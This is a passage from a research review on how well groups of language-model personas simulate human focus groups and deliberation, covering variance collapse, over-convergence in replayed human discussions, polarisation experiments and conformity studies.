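| After training on preferences between answers | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After a last stage of reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Second-stage model, trained again on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The first stage removed half of the spread and barely improved accuracy. The untrained model's answers, however, varied more than people's did and were further from the real respondents' answers on average. Ziaei also had to prompt it differently because it can't follow chat instructions, which might explain some of the difference. The election survey in the earlier table is consistent with this result, but it covers only four questions. Its ratio of 0.99 came from GPT-3, which was released before chat-style post-training became standard.

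The model trained on answers to the World Values Survey was the most accurate of the five and had the least spread. Its ratio of simulated to real SD was between 0.70 and 0.87 in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but 0.11 in Nigeria. If real Nigerians had an SD of 1.29, like the six people in the opening example, simulated ones would have an SD of 0.14. On a whole-number scale, about 2 per cent of them would differ from the rest by one point, and nearly nine out of ten groups of six would agree completely before anyone spoke. These ratios are based on only six questions, so the exact figure for Nigeria is uncertain, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

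Ziaei tried to fix the problem in two ways. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the shape of the human distribution made it much worse, with a ratio of 0.21. Mixing in answers from a model without the extra training raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of answers, but Nigeria's ratio was 0.36 after the mixing.

Training a model on people's answers can widen the range of its simulated answers. When Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a version trained on the participants' earlier answers, the spread ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the trained version was worse at telling people apart. The variance it explained through people's particular reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Checking only the SD would therefore have favoured the trained version.

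How closely each simulated person's opinions must match those of the people they represent depends on what the group is for. If a researcher only wants to watch how six varied strangers influence each other, it may be enough for their opinions to vary as much as real people's do. A company that wants to know why its older rural customers object to a new tariff needs the simulated older rural customers to raise the same objections as the real ones.

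### Stereotyped personas and richer ones

A persona made of demographic facts leads the model to play a typical member of a category. The Pew Research Center, summarising research on simulated respondents, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared answers from 18 models with those from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, and found weaknesses in how the models represented subgroups. The models' answers were also highly sensitive to prompt wording, so two researchers who describe the same people differently could start their simulated groups with different opinions.

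Adding detail to a persona seems to help only a little, even though it leaves less for stereotypes to fill in. The most detailed personas are digital twins, which combine a model with rich information about one particular individual (*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). Ahn and colleagues found that with an empty persona, the model explained 0.1 per cent of the variance in how people's answers deviated from the average. Demographics raised this to 2.2 per cent, and a full record of each person's earlier surveys, including personality and cognitive tests, raised it to 4.4 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the same kind of records. Yao's finding that a one-sentence occupation gave most of the gain in variety also suggests that further detail adds little.

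The missing information is mostly about how people react to specific questions. In one of the datasets, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues separate stable opinions from chance. About 61 per cent of the variance in people's deviations was stable, of which 55 points came from a person's reaction to each question and only six from a general habit of answering high or low. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes coriander, which no description of the person's age, income or personality would reveal.

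Personas did help with some questions. On ten questions about whether people supported a policy, the model's predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance through these specific reactions, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. A simulated focus group about politics may therefore start with more realistic differences than one about breakfast cereal.

The most encouraging result for rich personas comes from a study that interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each. Models given the interviews reproduced the participants' answers to a general social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did when they retook it two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues object that a model can score this high without knowing anything about the individual. If people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time, a relative score of 85 per cent means that 68 per cent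 of the model's answers match. A model could do that by giving the most common answer to any question on which 68 per cent of people agree. Nobody had compared the interview-based models with such a baseline, so the study does not show how much the interviews contributed to the variety of the answers.

A person's own earlier answer is far more informative than any persona tested here. In the repeated survey, earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the stable, question-specific differences between people, while the model recovered about 10 per cent. To start a simulated group with a human range of opinion, a researcher would do better to ask real people the question first and give each simulated participant one person's answer and reason, as Chuang and colleagues did.

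## Replays of real human groups with simulated members

A replay avoids the problem of narrow starting opinions by giving each simulated participant the starting opinion of one member of a real group. Two of the four studies here do this. In the other two, the simulated participants are told what kind of person to play but not what that person thought beforehand, so any final difference between the simulated and real groups may have been there from the start.

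### Private ratings that converge too far

The largest replay uses the DEBATE discussions, in which members gave private ratings before and after a series of posts and one-to-one chats. Chuang and colleagues recruited 2,832 people living in the United States and kept the 697 groups (2,788 members) that completed every stage properly. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified", which the researchers chose because Americans disagree about them. A session took 25 to 30 minutes.

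The simulated discussions began with the real people's first posts, and after that the simulated participants read only each other's. Chuang and colleagues also tried an easier version, in which the model read the real people's messages and wrote only the next one. Errors were smaller in this version, so simulated discussions seem to drift away from human ones as the models respond to their own earlier output.

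The table gives the average change in within-group SD on the six-point scale for three of the seven models tested. Each arrow leads from the ordinary model to the same model after further training on human discussions. The private figures come from members' own ratings. For the public figures, another model rated the posts on the same scale, and its ratings matched those of human annotators about 90 per cent of the time.

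| Test groups and opinions | Real groups | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics used in the training, public | -0.08 | -0.18 → -0.11 | -0.33 → -0.14 | -0.35 → -0.12 |
| Topics used in the training, private | -0.10 | -0.34 → -0.06 | -0.58 → -0.08 | -0.48 → -0.22 |
| Topics left out of the training, public | -0.11 | -0.10 → -0.08 | -0.46 → -0.27 | -0.56 → -0.25 |
| Topics left out of the training, private | -0.08 | -0.47 → -0.12 | -0.67 → -0.30 | -0.62 → -0.20 |

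The ordinary models' groups converged more than the human groups in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama's public posts on the second set of topics, where the simulated and human groups converged about equally. In private ratings, the simulated groups converged between three and a half and eight times as much as the real ones.

Real members converged by similar small amounts in public and in private. The simulated participants converged more in private, which is the reverse of what happens when people go along with a group only in public. This may be partly because the final question asked for a rating "based on your previous discussions", which may have led the model to summarise the conversation instead of giving the person's own view. A simulated participant also has nothing to gain by hiding an opinion from the others, so its "private" rating is another answer produced from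 the same transcript.

The simulated groups converged too much partly because the models gave too much weight to the other person. Both people and simulated participants tended to move towards their first chat partner's position, but the simulated ones did so much more predictably. For the human participants, Chuang and colleagues modelled a person's new private opinion as a weighted average of their old one and their partner's public position, with best-fitting weights of about 0.92 and 0.08. Someone at 2 who talks to someone at 5 therefore moves to about 2.2, which usually means no change on a six-point scale.

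The simulated participants also moved away from the ends of the scale too readily. One real participant began at 1, certain that news organisations did a poor job of reporting on government leaders, and still called them very biased in the last round. Llama's simulation of this participant said they had changed their mind, praised independent fact-checkers and ended at 6.

A simulation can get the direction of a shift wrong, as well as the amount of convergence. In a subset of 39 groups, the real members' private ratings fell by an average of 0.36 points, towards disagreeing with the statements, while those of the Llama groups rose by 0.14. These figures don't measure group polarisation, because they don't account for which way each group leaned at the start.

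Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. Llama's private ratings still converged by 0.33 at temperature 0 and 0.27 at temperature 1. The starting opinion mattered much more. When Chuang and colleagues removed the person's initial rating, reason and first post from GPT-4o mini's instructions, the SD of its private ratings fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. Many simulated focus groups give participants only a demographic persona, so they may over-converge even more than the replays.

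The DEBATE sessions were short and took place by text, with no moderator and no group conversation. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, not a representative sample of Americans.

### Training on human discussions

The extra training in the table is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Each of the 17,057 examples for Llama paired what a real participant had seen so far with the message that person wrote next, which the model learned to produce. It was not trained to keep a group's opinions apart, so any improvement in convergence came from imitating how people write and respond.

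Fine-tuning brought a large improvement. On topics that other groups had discussed in the training data, the fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen had private convergence slightly below the human figure. The fine-tuned copy of the news sceptic ended at 1. More simulated participants stayed at the ends of the scale, as people do.

On topics left out of the training, Qwen's private ratings still converged almost four times as much as the human ones, and Mistral's two and a half times as much. A company simulating group discussions of a new product would be in this situation, unless it first held enough human discussions of similar products to train on.

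The fine-tuned models were also poor at predicting particular people and groups. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's error in predicting a person's final private rating from 1.81 to 0.98 points, which is still about one step on a six-point scale. Its error in predicting the change in each group's SD fell from 0.80 to 0.56, but the average change in the real groups was only 0.10. The model therefore reproduced the average without identifying which groups converged and which spread apart. Some of this error is unavoidable, since one member's change of mind has a large effect on the spread of a group of four.

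Chuang and colleagues also used messages from the test groups to decide which stage of training to keep. This gives the fine-tuned models a slight advantage, though probably not enough to explain such large changes. A fairer test would have set aside a third batch of groups for that choice.

### When a group counts as unanimous

DEBATE measures how far opinions spread. Shao (2026) shows in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* that measurements of full consensus, where everyone gives the same answer, depend heavily on how researchers score silent members.

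The human data come from DeliData, a public collection of 500 online discussions of the Wason card selection task. Participants see four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and choose which ones they must turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, because only those cards could break the rule. Participants chose cards alone, discussed the puzzle in a text chat and then chose again. Only 11 per cent chose correctly before the discussion.

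Shao used 400 of the groups to set up the simulation, kept 100 for the test, and published the plan before running the test. Each simulated participant received one real person's starting selection, an instruction to defend it, and a reminder of it at every turn. It didn't receive the correct answer, any demographics, or the other participants' selections. A single model, deepseek-v4-flash, simulated the participants, answering directly in chat mode and working through the problem first in reasoning mode.

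The same 100 human groups gave four different rates of full consensus:

| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Every member, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

Suppose three members of a group of four discuss the puzzle and settle on the same two cards, while the fourth never posts. The software still holds the fourth member's initial selection. If it differs from the others' choice, the group counts as unanimous only when that selection is excluded. About one in five participants never posted, so excluding their selections more than doubles the human consensus rate.

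Simulated participants could pass at any turn, but only 0.2 per cent said nothing throughout. Counting every member's last recorded selection therefore lowers the human unanimity rate but barely changes the simulated one. Counted this way, 86.0 per cent of chat-mode groups and 96.0 per cent of reasoning-mode groups were unanimous, 62 and 72 percentage points above the human rate.

The fairer comparison uses the 45 groups in which every human spoke. The humans reached full consensus in 51.1 per cent of these groups, compared with 85.2 per cent for chat mode and 95.6 per cent for reasoning mode. The gaps shrink to 34 and 44 points, so roughly two fifths of the apparent over-convergence came from the scoring. The remaining gaps are large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points for chat mode. Using submitted answers in 98 groups gives almost identical gaps.

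Shao adopted the fairer comparison only after seeing the results. The 45 groups were also smaller than the others, averaging 3.2 members against 4.4, and small groups reach agreement more easily, so the gap might differ in larger ones. When every discussion continued to its full length, the rates were 87 and 100 per cent, so stopping discussions once everyone agreed did not cause the over-convergence.

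### Agreement without discussion

Members of a unanimous group may have reached agreement through discussion or arrived at the same answer separately. To distinguish these cases, Shao reran the simulations without letting participants see what the others wrote, keeping everything else the same.

| Full consensus | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants' messages hidden | 31% | 91% |
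| Other participants' messages visible | 87% | 100% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on seeing the others' messages, but in reasoning mode it hardly did. The simulated participants started with different, mostly wrong selections and were told to defend them, yet in 91 per cent of groups every member independently dropped theirs and solved the puzzle. Only 17 per cent of final answers in the main reasoning-mode runs kept the assigned selection, compared with 35 per cent in chat mode. This agreement reflects the model's own view of the problem, which comes through despite the persona.

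The groups also agreed on wrong answers, so that explanation doesn't make the result irrelevant to opinions, which have no correct solution. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, keeping the logic the same, so that the model couldn't rely on the well-known answer. The next table shows the shares of all 100 groups that agreed unanimously on the right answer and on a wrong one.

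| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, counting silent members | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode, original cards | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode, original cards | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded cards | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded cards | 25% | 74% |

With the reworded cards, nearly all the reasoning-mode groups were still unanimous, but three quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimity in a simulated group is therefore very weak evidence that its members found a good argument. An analyst reading a focus group transcript usually has no answer key, so they couldn't tell whether the group had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one.

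Discussion also spread errors. When chat-mode participants couldn't see each other's messages, 5 per cent of groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 32 per cent when they could. Shao ran the hidden-message test only on the original cards, so it is unclear whether the wrong agreement on the reworded cards came from discussion or from a shared mistake.

Instructing simulated participants to defend their assigned selection lowered the share of chat-mode groups reaching full consensus from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent. When the reminder was added at every turn, the share rose slightly to 86.0 per cent. A simulated participant seems to need a starting opinion, as GPT-4o mini's results in DEBATE suggest, but repeating it doesn't make the participant more stubborn.

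### A discussion where the error ran the other way

Shao also replayed five groups, 20 students in all, from a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight of the students had looked for jobs and twelve hadn't. The average positions of these two sets of students, measured across five ratings together, were 2.59 apart before they read about the subject and 0.60 apart after the discussion.

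The simulated students were more stubborn than the real ones, closing only about a third as much distance. Reminding them of their opinions at every turn raised this to 64 per cent, although one might expect reminders to make them hold on more firmly.

This evidence is very weak. Shao ran each version once and treats the result as descriptive only. The measure is also different, since it tracks the distance between two categories of students rather than agreement within each discussion group. DEBATE consists largely of matters of opinion, and its simulated groups over-converged on those, so the classroom result does not show that simulated groups over-converge on puzzles and under-converge on opinions. It is better taken as a warning that the error can change direction with the task, the language or the model.

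### Groups that advise on foreign policy

A test on foreign policy used many more groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran experiments that the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues published in 2022. The human participants talked in online chatrooms, 1,658 of them in 406 groups of equals and 1,555 in 365 groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers.

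Each group considered three problems, and the experimenters varied one detail in each. In the first, about an epidemic, members chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. In the second, members judged whether a military incident was deliberate, and the experimenters varied whether anyone had died. In the third, members rated a proposal that came from either an adversary or someone else. The effect of each detail is the difference between groups that saw one version and groups that saw the other.

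Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play every member. Each simulated group matched a real one in size, roles and the versions it saw. The members' personas combined real survey answers with a short description of the person. The researchers drew these personas separately from the people they replaced and didn't give them anyone's starting opinion, so the simulated members don't correspond to individual members of the real groups.

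The detail changed decisions in the same direction for human and simulated groups in five of the six comparisons (three problems in two kinds of group). This is encouraging but not decisive, since random guesses would match at least five of six directions about one time in nine. In four of the six, the human and simulated results agreed on both the direction of the effect and whether it was statistically significant. Effect sizes differed significantly in three of the six.

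One of the failures was in groups of equals, where deaths made real people more likely to see the military incident as deliberate but had no clear effect on the simulated members. In the transcripts, the simulated members focused on the words "without further information" in the scenario and urged everyone to gather intelligence before judging.

A simulation can match the direction of an effect whether or not its members still disagree at the end. The table gives the average within-group variance of final answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

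| Problem | Humans, equals | Simulated, equals | Humans, with a leader | Simulated, with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic gamble | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Hostile intent | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Adversary's proposal | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

On the epidemic problem, members of the simulated groups disagreed about as much as members of the human groups, or slightly more. Members had only two options there, so if all groups had four members and every divided group had one dissenter, a variance of 0.130 would mean that about half of the groups were divided, and 0.203 that about four fifths were. On the other two problems, the simulated groups' variance was only about 30 to 60 per cent of the human figure.

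The cause of the narrow range of answers at the end is uncertain because there are no ratings from before the discussion. The transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined suggest that simulated members rarely changed their positions while talking. If so, their answers were probably too similar before anyone spoke, and the narrow range was variance collapse rather than over-convergence. On the epidemic problem, by contrast, the personas included attitudes to risk that gave members a clear reason to choose differently.

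In groups of equals, the human figures understate disagreement, because people who believed that the group was unanimous reported its decision instead of their own preference. The gaps on hostile intent and on the adversary's proposal may therefore be even larger, and the excess on the epidemic problem may be smaller. Zhu and colleagues could use only 879 of the 1,619 eligible pairs of results, including 133 of 495 for hostile intent, because many simulated groups had at least one member whose final answer they couldn't code.

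Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which experiments are worth running with people. In their experiments on individuals, simulated answers added little to the human data. Combining them with a quarter of the human answers estimated the effects with an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the human answers alone. The simulation also failed to identify which kinds of people an experiment would affect most. In 108 tests, it never correctly detected a significant difference between types of people.

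Zhu and colleagues also report that *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated groups on a reasoning task. Both kinds of group beat their average member's first answer more often than their best member's, but the simulated groups converged earlier. This fits the card task, in which 76 per cent of reasoning-mode groups had shared a single answer at least once by the second round.

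### Reading about politics instead of meeting people

The participants in America in One Room became less hostile towards the other party over a weekend together. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether simulated participants would do the same. They gave models the demographics and party of the 526 real participants, asked them survey questions, showed them balanced briefing material on the policies, and asked again. The models answered with a number from 0 to 10 and didn't see their earlier answers.

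The sharpest differences appeared on five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. The table shows the average change in agreement after the briefing. Wali and Tayyab take a fall to mean less hostility.

| | Participants | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 523 | -0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | -1.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | -1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | -1.04 |
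| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |

Three models' personas softened far more than people did, DeepSeek V3's barely changed, and GPT-5.1's became more hostile. This happened with GPT-5.1's Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, so a bias towards one party can't explain the increased hostility.

Wali and Tayyab conclude that three of the models overshot the human change by a factor of five to seven. That factor is too high because they calculated the human average without reversing the one favourable statement. Agreeing more with that statement is a sign of less hostility, while the other four statements are hostile. The next table shows each statement and the average with the favourable one reversed.

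| Statement about the other side | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | -0.01 | +1.28 | -1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | -0.30 | +0.46 | -2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | -1.41 | +0.17 | -3.25 |
| They have good reasons (favourable) | +1.01 | -0.08 | -0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | -0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average as published | -0.21 | +0.50 | -1.36 |
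| Average with the favourable statement reversed | -0.62 | +0.53 | -1.31 |

After the correction, people softened by 0.62 points and Gemini by 1.31, about twice as much. GPT-5.1 still moved the wrong way. On the separate statements, people became much more willing to accept that the other side had good reasons, but neither model did, a failure that the averages hide.

The largest problem with the comparison, which Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, is that the models only read text, while the real participants also talked in moderated groups with members of the other party and heard experts answer questions. Meeting opponents may well be what persuades people that those opponents have reasons for their views. If so, it is unfair to count the missing effect against GPT-5.1, because it had no such meeting.

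Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the models responded to the briefing as readers do. They replaced the policy material with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both softened towards the other party by 0.75 points, more than the real participants did after a weekend. The articles had nothing to do with politics, so much of the movement seems to come from putting any long text before the question.

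The wording of the question also mattered. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party instead of writing "those people", Gemini's change shrank from -1.36 to -0.34. The phrase may be ambiguous when a model is given one question at a time, whereas participants would have understood it from the rest of the survey.

In an exploratory version, the models also read responses from other simulated participants before answering again. This made GPT-5.1 more human-like, shrinking its shift towards hostility from +0.50 to +0.17, but it nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. This version is the closest the study comes to a focus group, and its results suggest that a fix for one model may not work for another.

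Because the personas contained no starting opinions, the simulated participants also started with different views from the real ones. When rating whether the other side believes untrue things, real participants averaged 7.67 beforehand and GPT-5.1's personas averaged 4.47. The real participants were nearer the top of the scale and so had less room to become more hostile, which could explain some of the difference in direction.

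### How old the models are

The models in these four studies span about two years of development, and none was released in late 2026. Zhu and colleagues published in late November 2026 but used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, two of which, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also date from 2024. Wali and Tayyab ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026 on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The newest evidence is the card task, which Shao ran on deepseek-v4-flash in July 2026.

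These studies don't suggest that over-convergence disappears as models improve, though newer models may be better at staying in character. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5, the newest of the fine-tuned models, converged more than the older Llama 3.1, though it is also half the size. On the card task, the mode that reasoned more carefully agreed more often and gave up its assigned opinions sooner. If that pattern holds, a more capable model could be worse at simulating a group of people who are wrong in different ways, unless developers or users train it to keep to its assigned opinions.

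## Controlled experiments on groups made only of language models

Replays show that simulated groups often converge too far, but they are less useful for finding out why. Researchers have also run many discussions with no human group to match, changing one feature at a time, such as the number of participants or whose messages each one reads. If the outcome changes, that feature probably caused it, at least for the model tested. These experiments can't show what people would have done in the same situation, so their results can only be loosely compared with human ones.

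### An attempt to reproduce group polarisation

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* reports a close replication of Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four participants with starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, on a scale from -3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed and then gave individual ratings. The researchers used three models released by 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B) and several wordings of the instructions, for a total of 24 versions of the experiment.

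Each group started at an average of 1.5, so group polarisation would have moved the average towards 3. The average shift was -0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between versions. The margin of error is roughly 0.22 either way, so the result is consistent with no shift but not with the +0.28 shift among the French students rating De Gaulle. In 21 of the 24 versions, the final average lay between 1 and 2, so the groups mostly compromised.

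The researchers then added to every participant's instructions one of five sentences based on explanations of how human groups behave. Four of the sentences should have increased polarisation and one should have reduced it.

| What the added sentence tells participants | Predicted effect on the shift | Actual effect | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | | | 2.5 |
| They agree more easily with arguments they haven't heard | up | +0.19 | 2.3 |
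| They would rather speak their mind than end up in the middle | up | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| The question is one of fact, not opinion | up | -0.03 | 2.8 |
| They care about the question | up | -0.08 | 3.8 |
| They don't want to hold the group up | down | -0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last effect was clearly different from zero. The effect of the sentence about new arguments came close, but even if it is real, it would have raised the average shift only to about +0.10.

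This is weak evidence against the human theories. Persuasive arguments theory requires members who know different arguments, and telling participants that they like new arguments doesn't give them any. The same model played all four participants, so they probably had few different arguments to exchange. The discussions were also very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns. If a turn is one person's contribution, some of the four usually said nothing before the group agreed. Longer discussion alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, since the participants who spoke their minds talked two and a half times as much and ended in nearly the same place.

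The result also depended on the wording of the participant descriptions. One description produced a shift of -0.44, so a researcher who tried only that one would have reported clear moderation.

### Simulations that do polarise

Other researchers have reported strong polarisation, but they often mean something different by the term. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, simulated 1,000 participants with GPT-3.5. Each had one of five political positions from left to right, most of them near the middle, and no other background. In every round, each participant wrote reasons for its position, chose whether to keep a contact or meet a random new one, and wrote a message to persuade that contact. It then read the messages it had received and updated its position.

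Neutral participants made up 40 per cent of the population at the start. Their share fell to 22.5 per cent when the subject was support for the two American parties, 5.1 per cent for an abortion ban and 0.4 per cent for gun control. The rest formed a left-wing and a right-wing camp, which is polarisation in the everyday sense. The population started out roughly balanced, so it had no initial lean to strengthen, and the result doesn't conflict with the compromises reached by the four-person groups.

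Participants could also avoid people they disagreed with. By the end, between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent of contacts were between members of the same camp. When Piao and colleagues replaced these chosen contacts with random or unchanging ones, one camp came to dominate instead. The second result is more relevant to focus groups, because their members can't choose whom they listen to. A moderator also doesn't ask members to persuade one another over repeated rounds.

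An earlier paper, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), reports that AI agents who discussed a topic in an echo chamber moved to extreme positions. This setting is closer to the like-minded groups in Colorado, though the finding concerns how extreme opinions became, not how the average moved.

*Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* uses a format more like a focus group. A handful of participants with fixed personas took turns posting on a forum for five rounds, and the researchers repeated the discussion 25 times with each model. One persona was an idealist who supports the proposal until someone offers a strong counterargument. The paper measures the average distance from neutral, and groups played by small and medium-sized models tended to move further from neutral, towards support. A general tendency to agree with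 whatever is proposed could produce the same pattern.

The study also measures whether a group ends up split, using the shares of members who support (s) and oppose (o) the proposal:

Fragmentation = 1 − |s − o| ÷ (s + o)

This score is twice the smaller side's share of everyone who took a side. Qwen2.5-72B's groups scored 0.74, so about 37 per cent of those with an opinion were in the minority. GPT-4o's groups scored 0.13, so the minority was less than 7 per cent. With the same personas and format, whether groups stayed divided or nearly agreed depended on the model.

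### Balanced groups that end on one side

Human groups divided into two equal camps usually move towards each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) tested how balanced groups of simulated participants behave. Each group had 25 members with occupations such as nurse or accountant, of whom twelve started in favour, twelve against and one neutral. They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. In each of ten rounds, every member wrote two or three sentences after reading what others had written in the previous round. Each group was simulated with one of three small models from 2024 or earlier. A fourth model rated each text on a seven-step scale without being told who had written it.

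The study's most useful feature is its control, in which the same 25 participants from every group also went through ten rounds alone. They started from the same first-round texts but then read only what they had written themselves. Any additional convergence in the group must therefore come from reading other participants' messages. Fadel and colleagues also varied how many messages each participant read. In the small-world network, members mostly read their neighbours in a ring, with a few links to distant members. In the clustered network, they mostly read others in their own half of the group.

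| Whose messages each participant read | Number of others | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world network | 6 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Clustered network | 6 to 7 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone's | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

The variance started at 0.573 on a scale from -1 to +1. In 98 of 108 discussions, the group ended with less variance than the same participants did alone. When everyone read everything, the typical SD fell by about 1.4 points on the -3 to +3 scale used in the opening example, compared with an average fall of 0.08 in Deliberative Polls. The formats differ too much for the ratio between these figures to mean much, but the gap is so large that format probably doesn't explain all of it.

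In 53 of the 108 discussions, everyone who still had an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started out equal. In 21 of those 53, all 25 participants ended at the same extreme. If members had simply moved towards the average of what they read, a balanced group would have ended near neutral.

The four-person groups, by contrast, compromised. Their members had to agree, and none started on the opposite side from the others, whereas the groups of 25 did not have to agree. Members of the large groups also saw only arguments, never ratings, so they had no numbers to compromise between. These differences could explain the different results, but nobody has tested them by changing one at a time.

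The model that rated the texts tended to judge them one step more extreme than a human annotator did, which may exaggerate how far opinions moved. This bias doesn't explain the convergence, because the participants' stated positions also varied less than in the control in 98 of 108 discussions.

### Giving in to a majority

In conformity experiments, researchers usually write the other participants' answers themselves and check whether the model abandons its own. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for such experiments. Later papers cite it as evidence that models follow unanimous majorities on factual and reasoning tasks, and that the size of the majority affects how strongly they conform.

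A model that changes its answer may be treating the majority as evidence or responding to something like social pressure, a distinction Deutsch and Gerard drew for people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that most earlier tests used questions with correct answers, and that few varied whether others could see the model's answer, whether anyone would evaluate it, or what relationship the participants had. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) varied such details and found that conformity rose when the instructions said the others had extra information, which is a reason to trust them. It also rose when votes carried names, counted towards a performance review, or involved colleagues the model would keep working with. Five of the six models tested responded to these social details.

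The models had no jobs to lose, so they were presumably reproducing how people write and behave in such situations. The description of a simulated focus group can therefore affect how much its members agree. For example, describing six participants as colleagues whose manager will read the transcript might produce more agreement than describing them as strangers, even with the same opinions and questions.

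### Whose majority it is

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Abrams and colleagues' test of whether people conform more to their own group. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, including a text version of Asch's line task, along with seven identical wrong answers from others. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7 per cent when the majority belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when it belonged to another group. In the human experiment they use for comparison, the rates for answers given aloud were 58 per cent with a majority from the person's own group and 8 per cent with a majority from another group. Both people and models conformed more to their own group, but group membership made far less difference to the models.

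Even almost meaningless group labels reduced conformity. It fell to 4.2 per cent when a model was told that it was in Group Blue and the others were in Group Green, and to 6.9 per cent when it was told that the others belonged to a different model family. A human majority had no clear effect on conformity among models labelled as AI assistants (11.8 per cent). Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human. The models were never asked to play human characters, so it is uncertain whether a simulated nurse would favour other simulated nurses.

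An ally also affects models and people differently. In Asch's experiments, one person who gave correct answers cut errors to a quarter. Soffer and colleagues added a participant who gave the correct answer and varied which group it came from.

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
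| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An outsider who contradicted the model's own group made the model more likely to follow that group's wrong answer. This may be because the outsider made the division between the groups more noticeable, which would fit self-categorisation theory, although the experiment didn't test this. A human dissenter encourages others to speak up, but if this explanation is right, a simulated one might not.

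Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic conformity rate, to 6.7 per cent, and made most of the effects of group labels too small to detect. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* found the same tendency in its forum discussions. GPT-4o conformed most, in 19.45 per cent of its opportunities to change position, and the reasoning model o1-mini conformed least, in 3.13 per cent. The paper concludes that smaller models conform more, but GPT-4o is not a small model, and most of the models without special reasoning training conformed at rates between 10 and 20 per cent whatever their size.

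Reasoning doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement, however. In Shao's card task, participants in reasoning mode mostly reached the same answer even when they couldn't see one another's messages. Reasoning may make a model's answer depend less on the other participants and more on what it would have answered without a persona.

### Group size and meeting format

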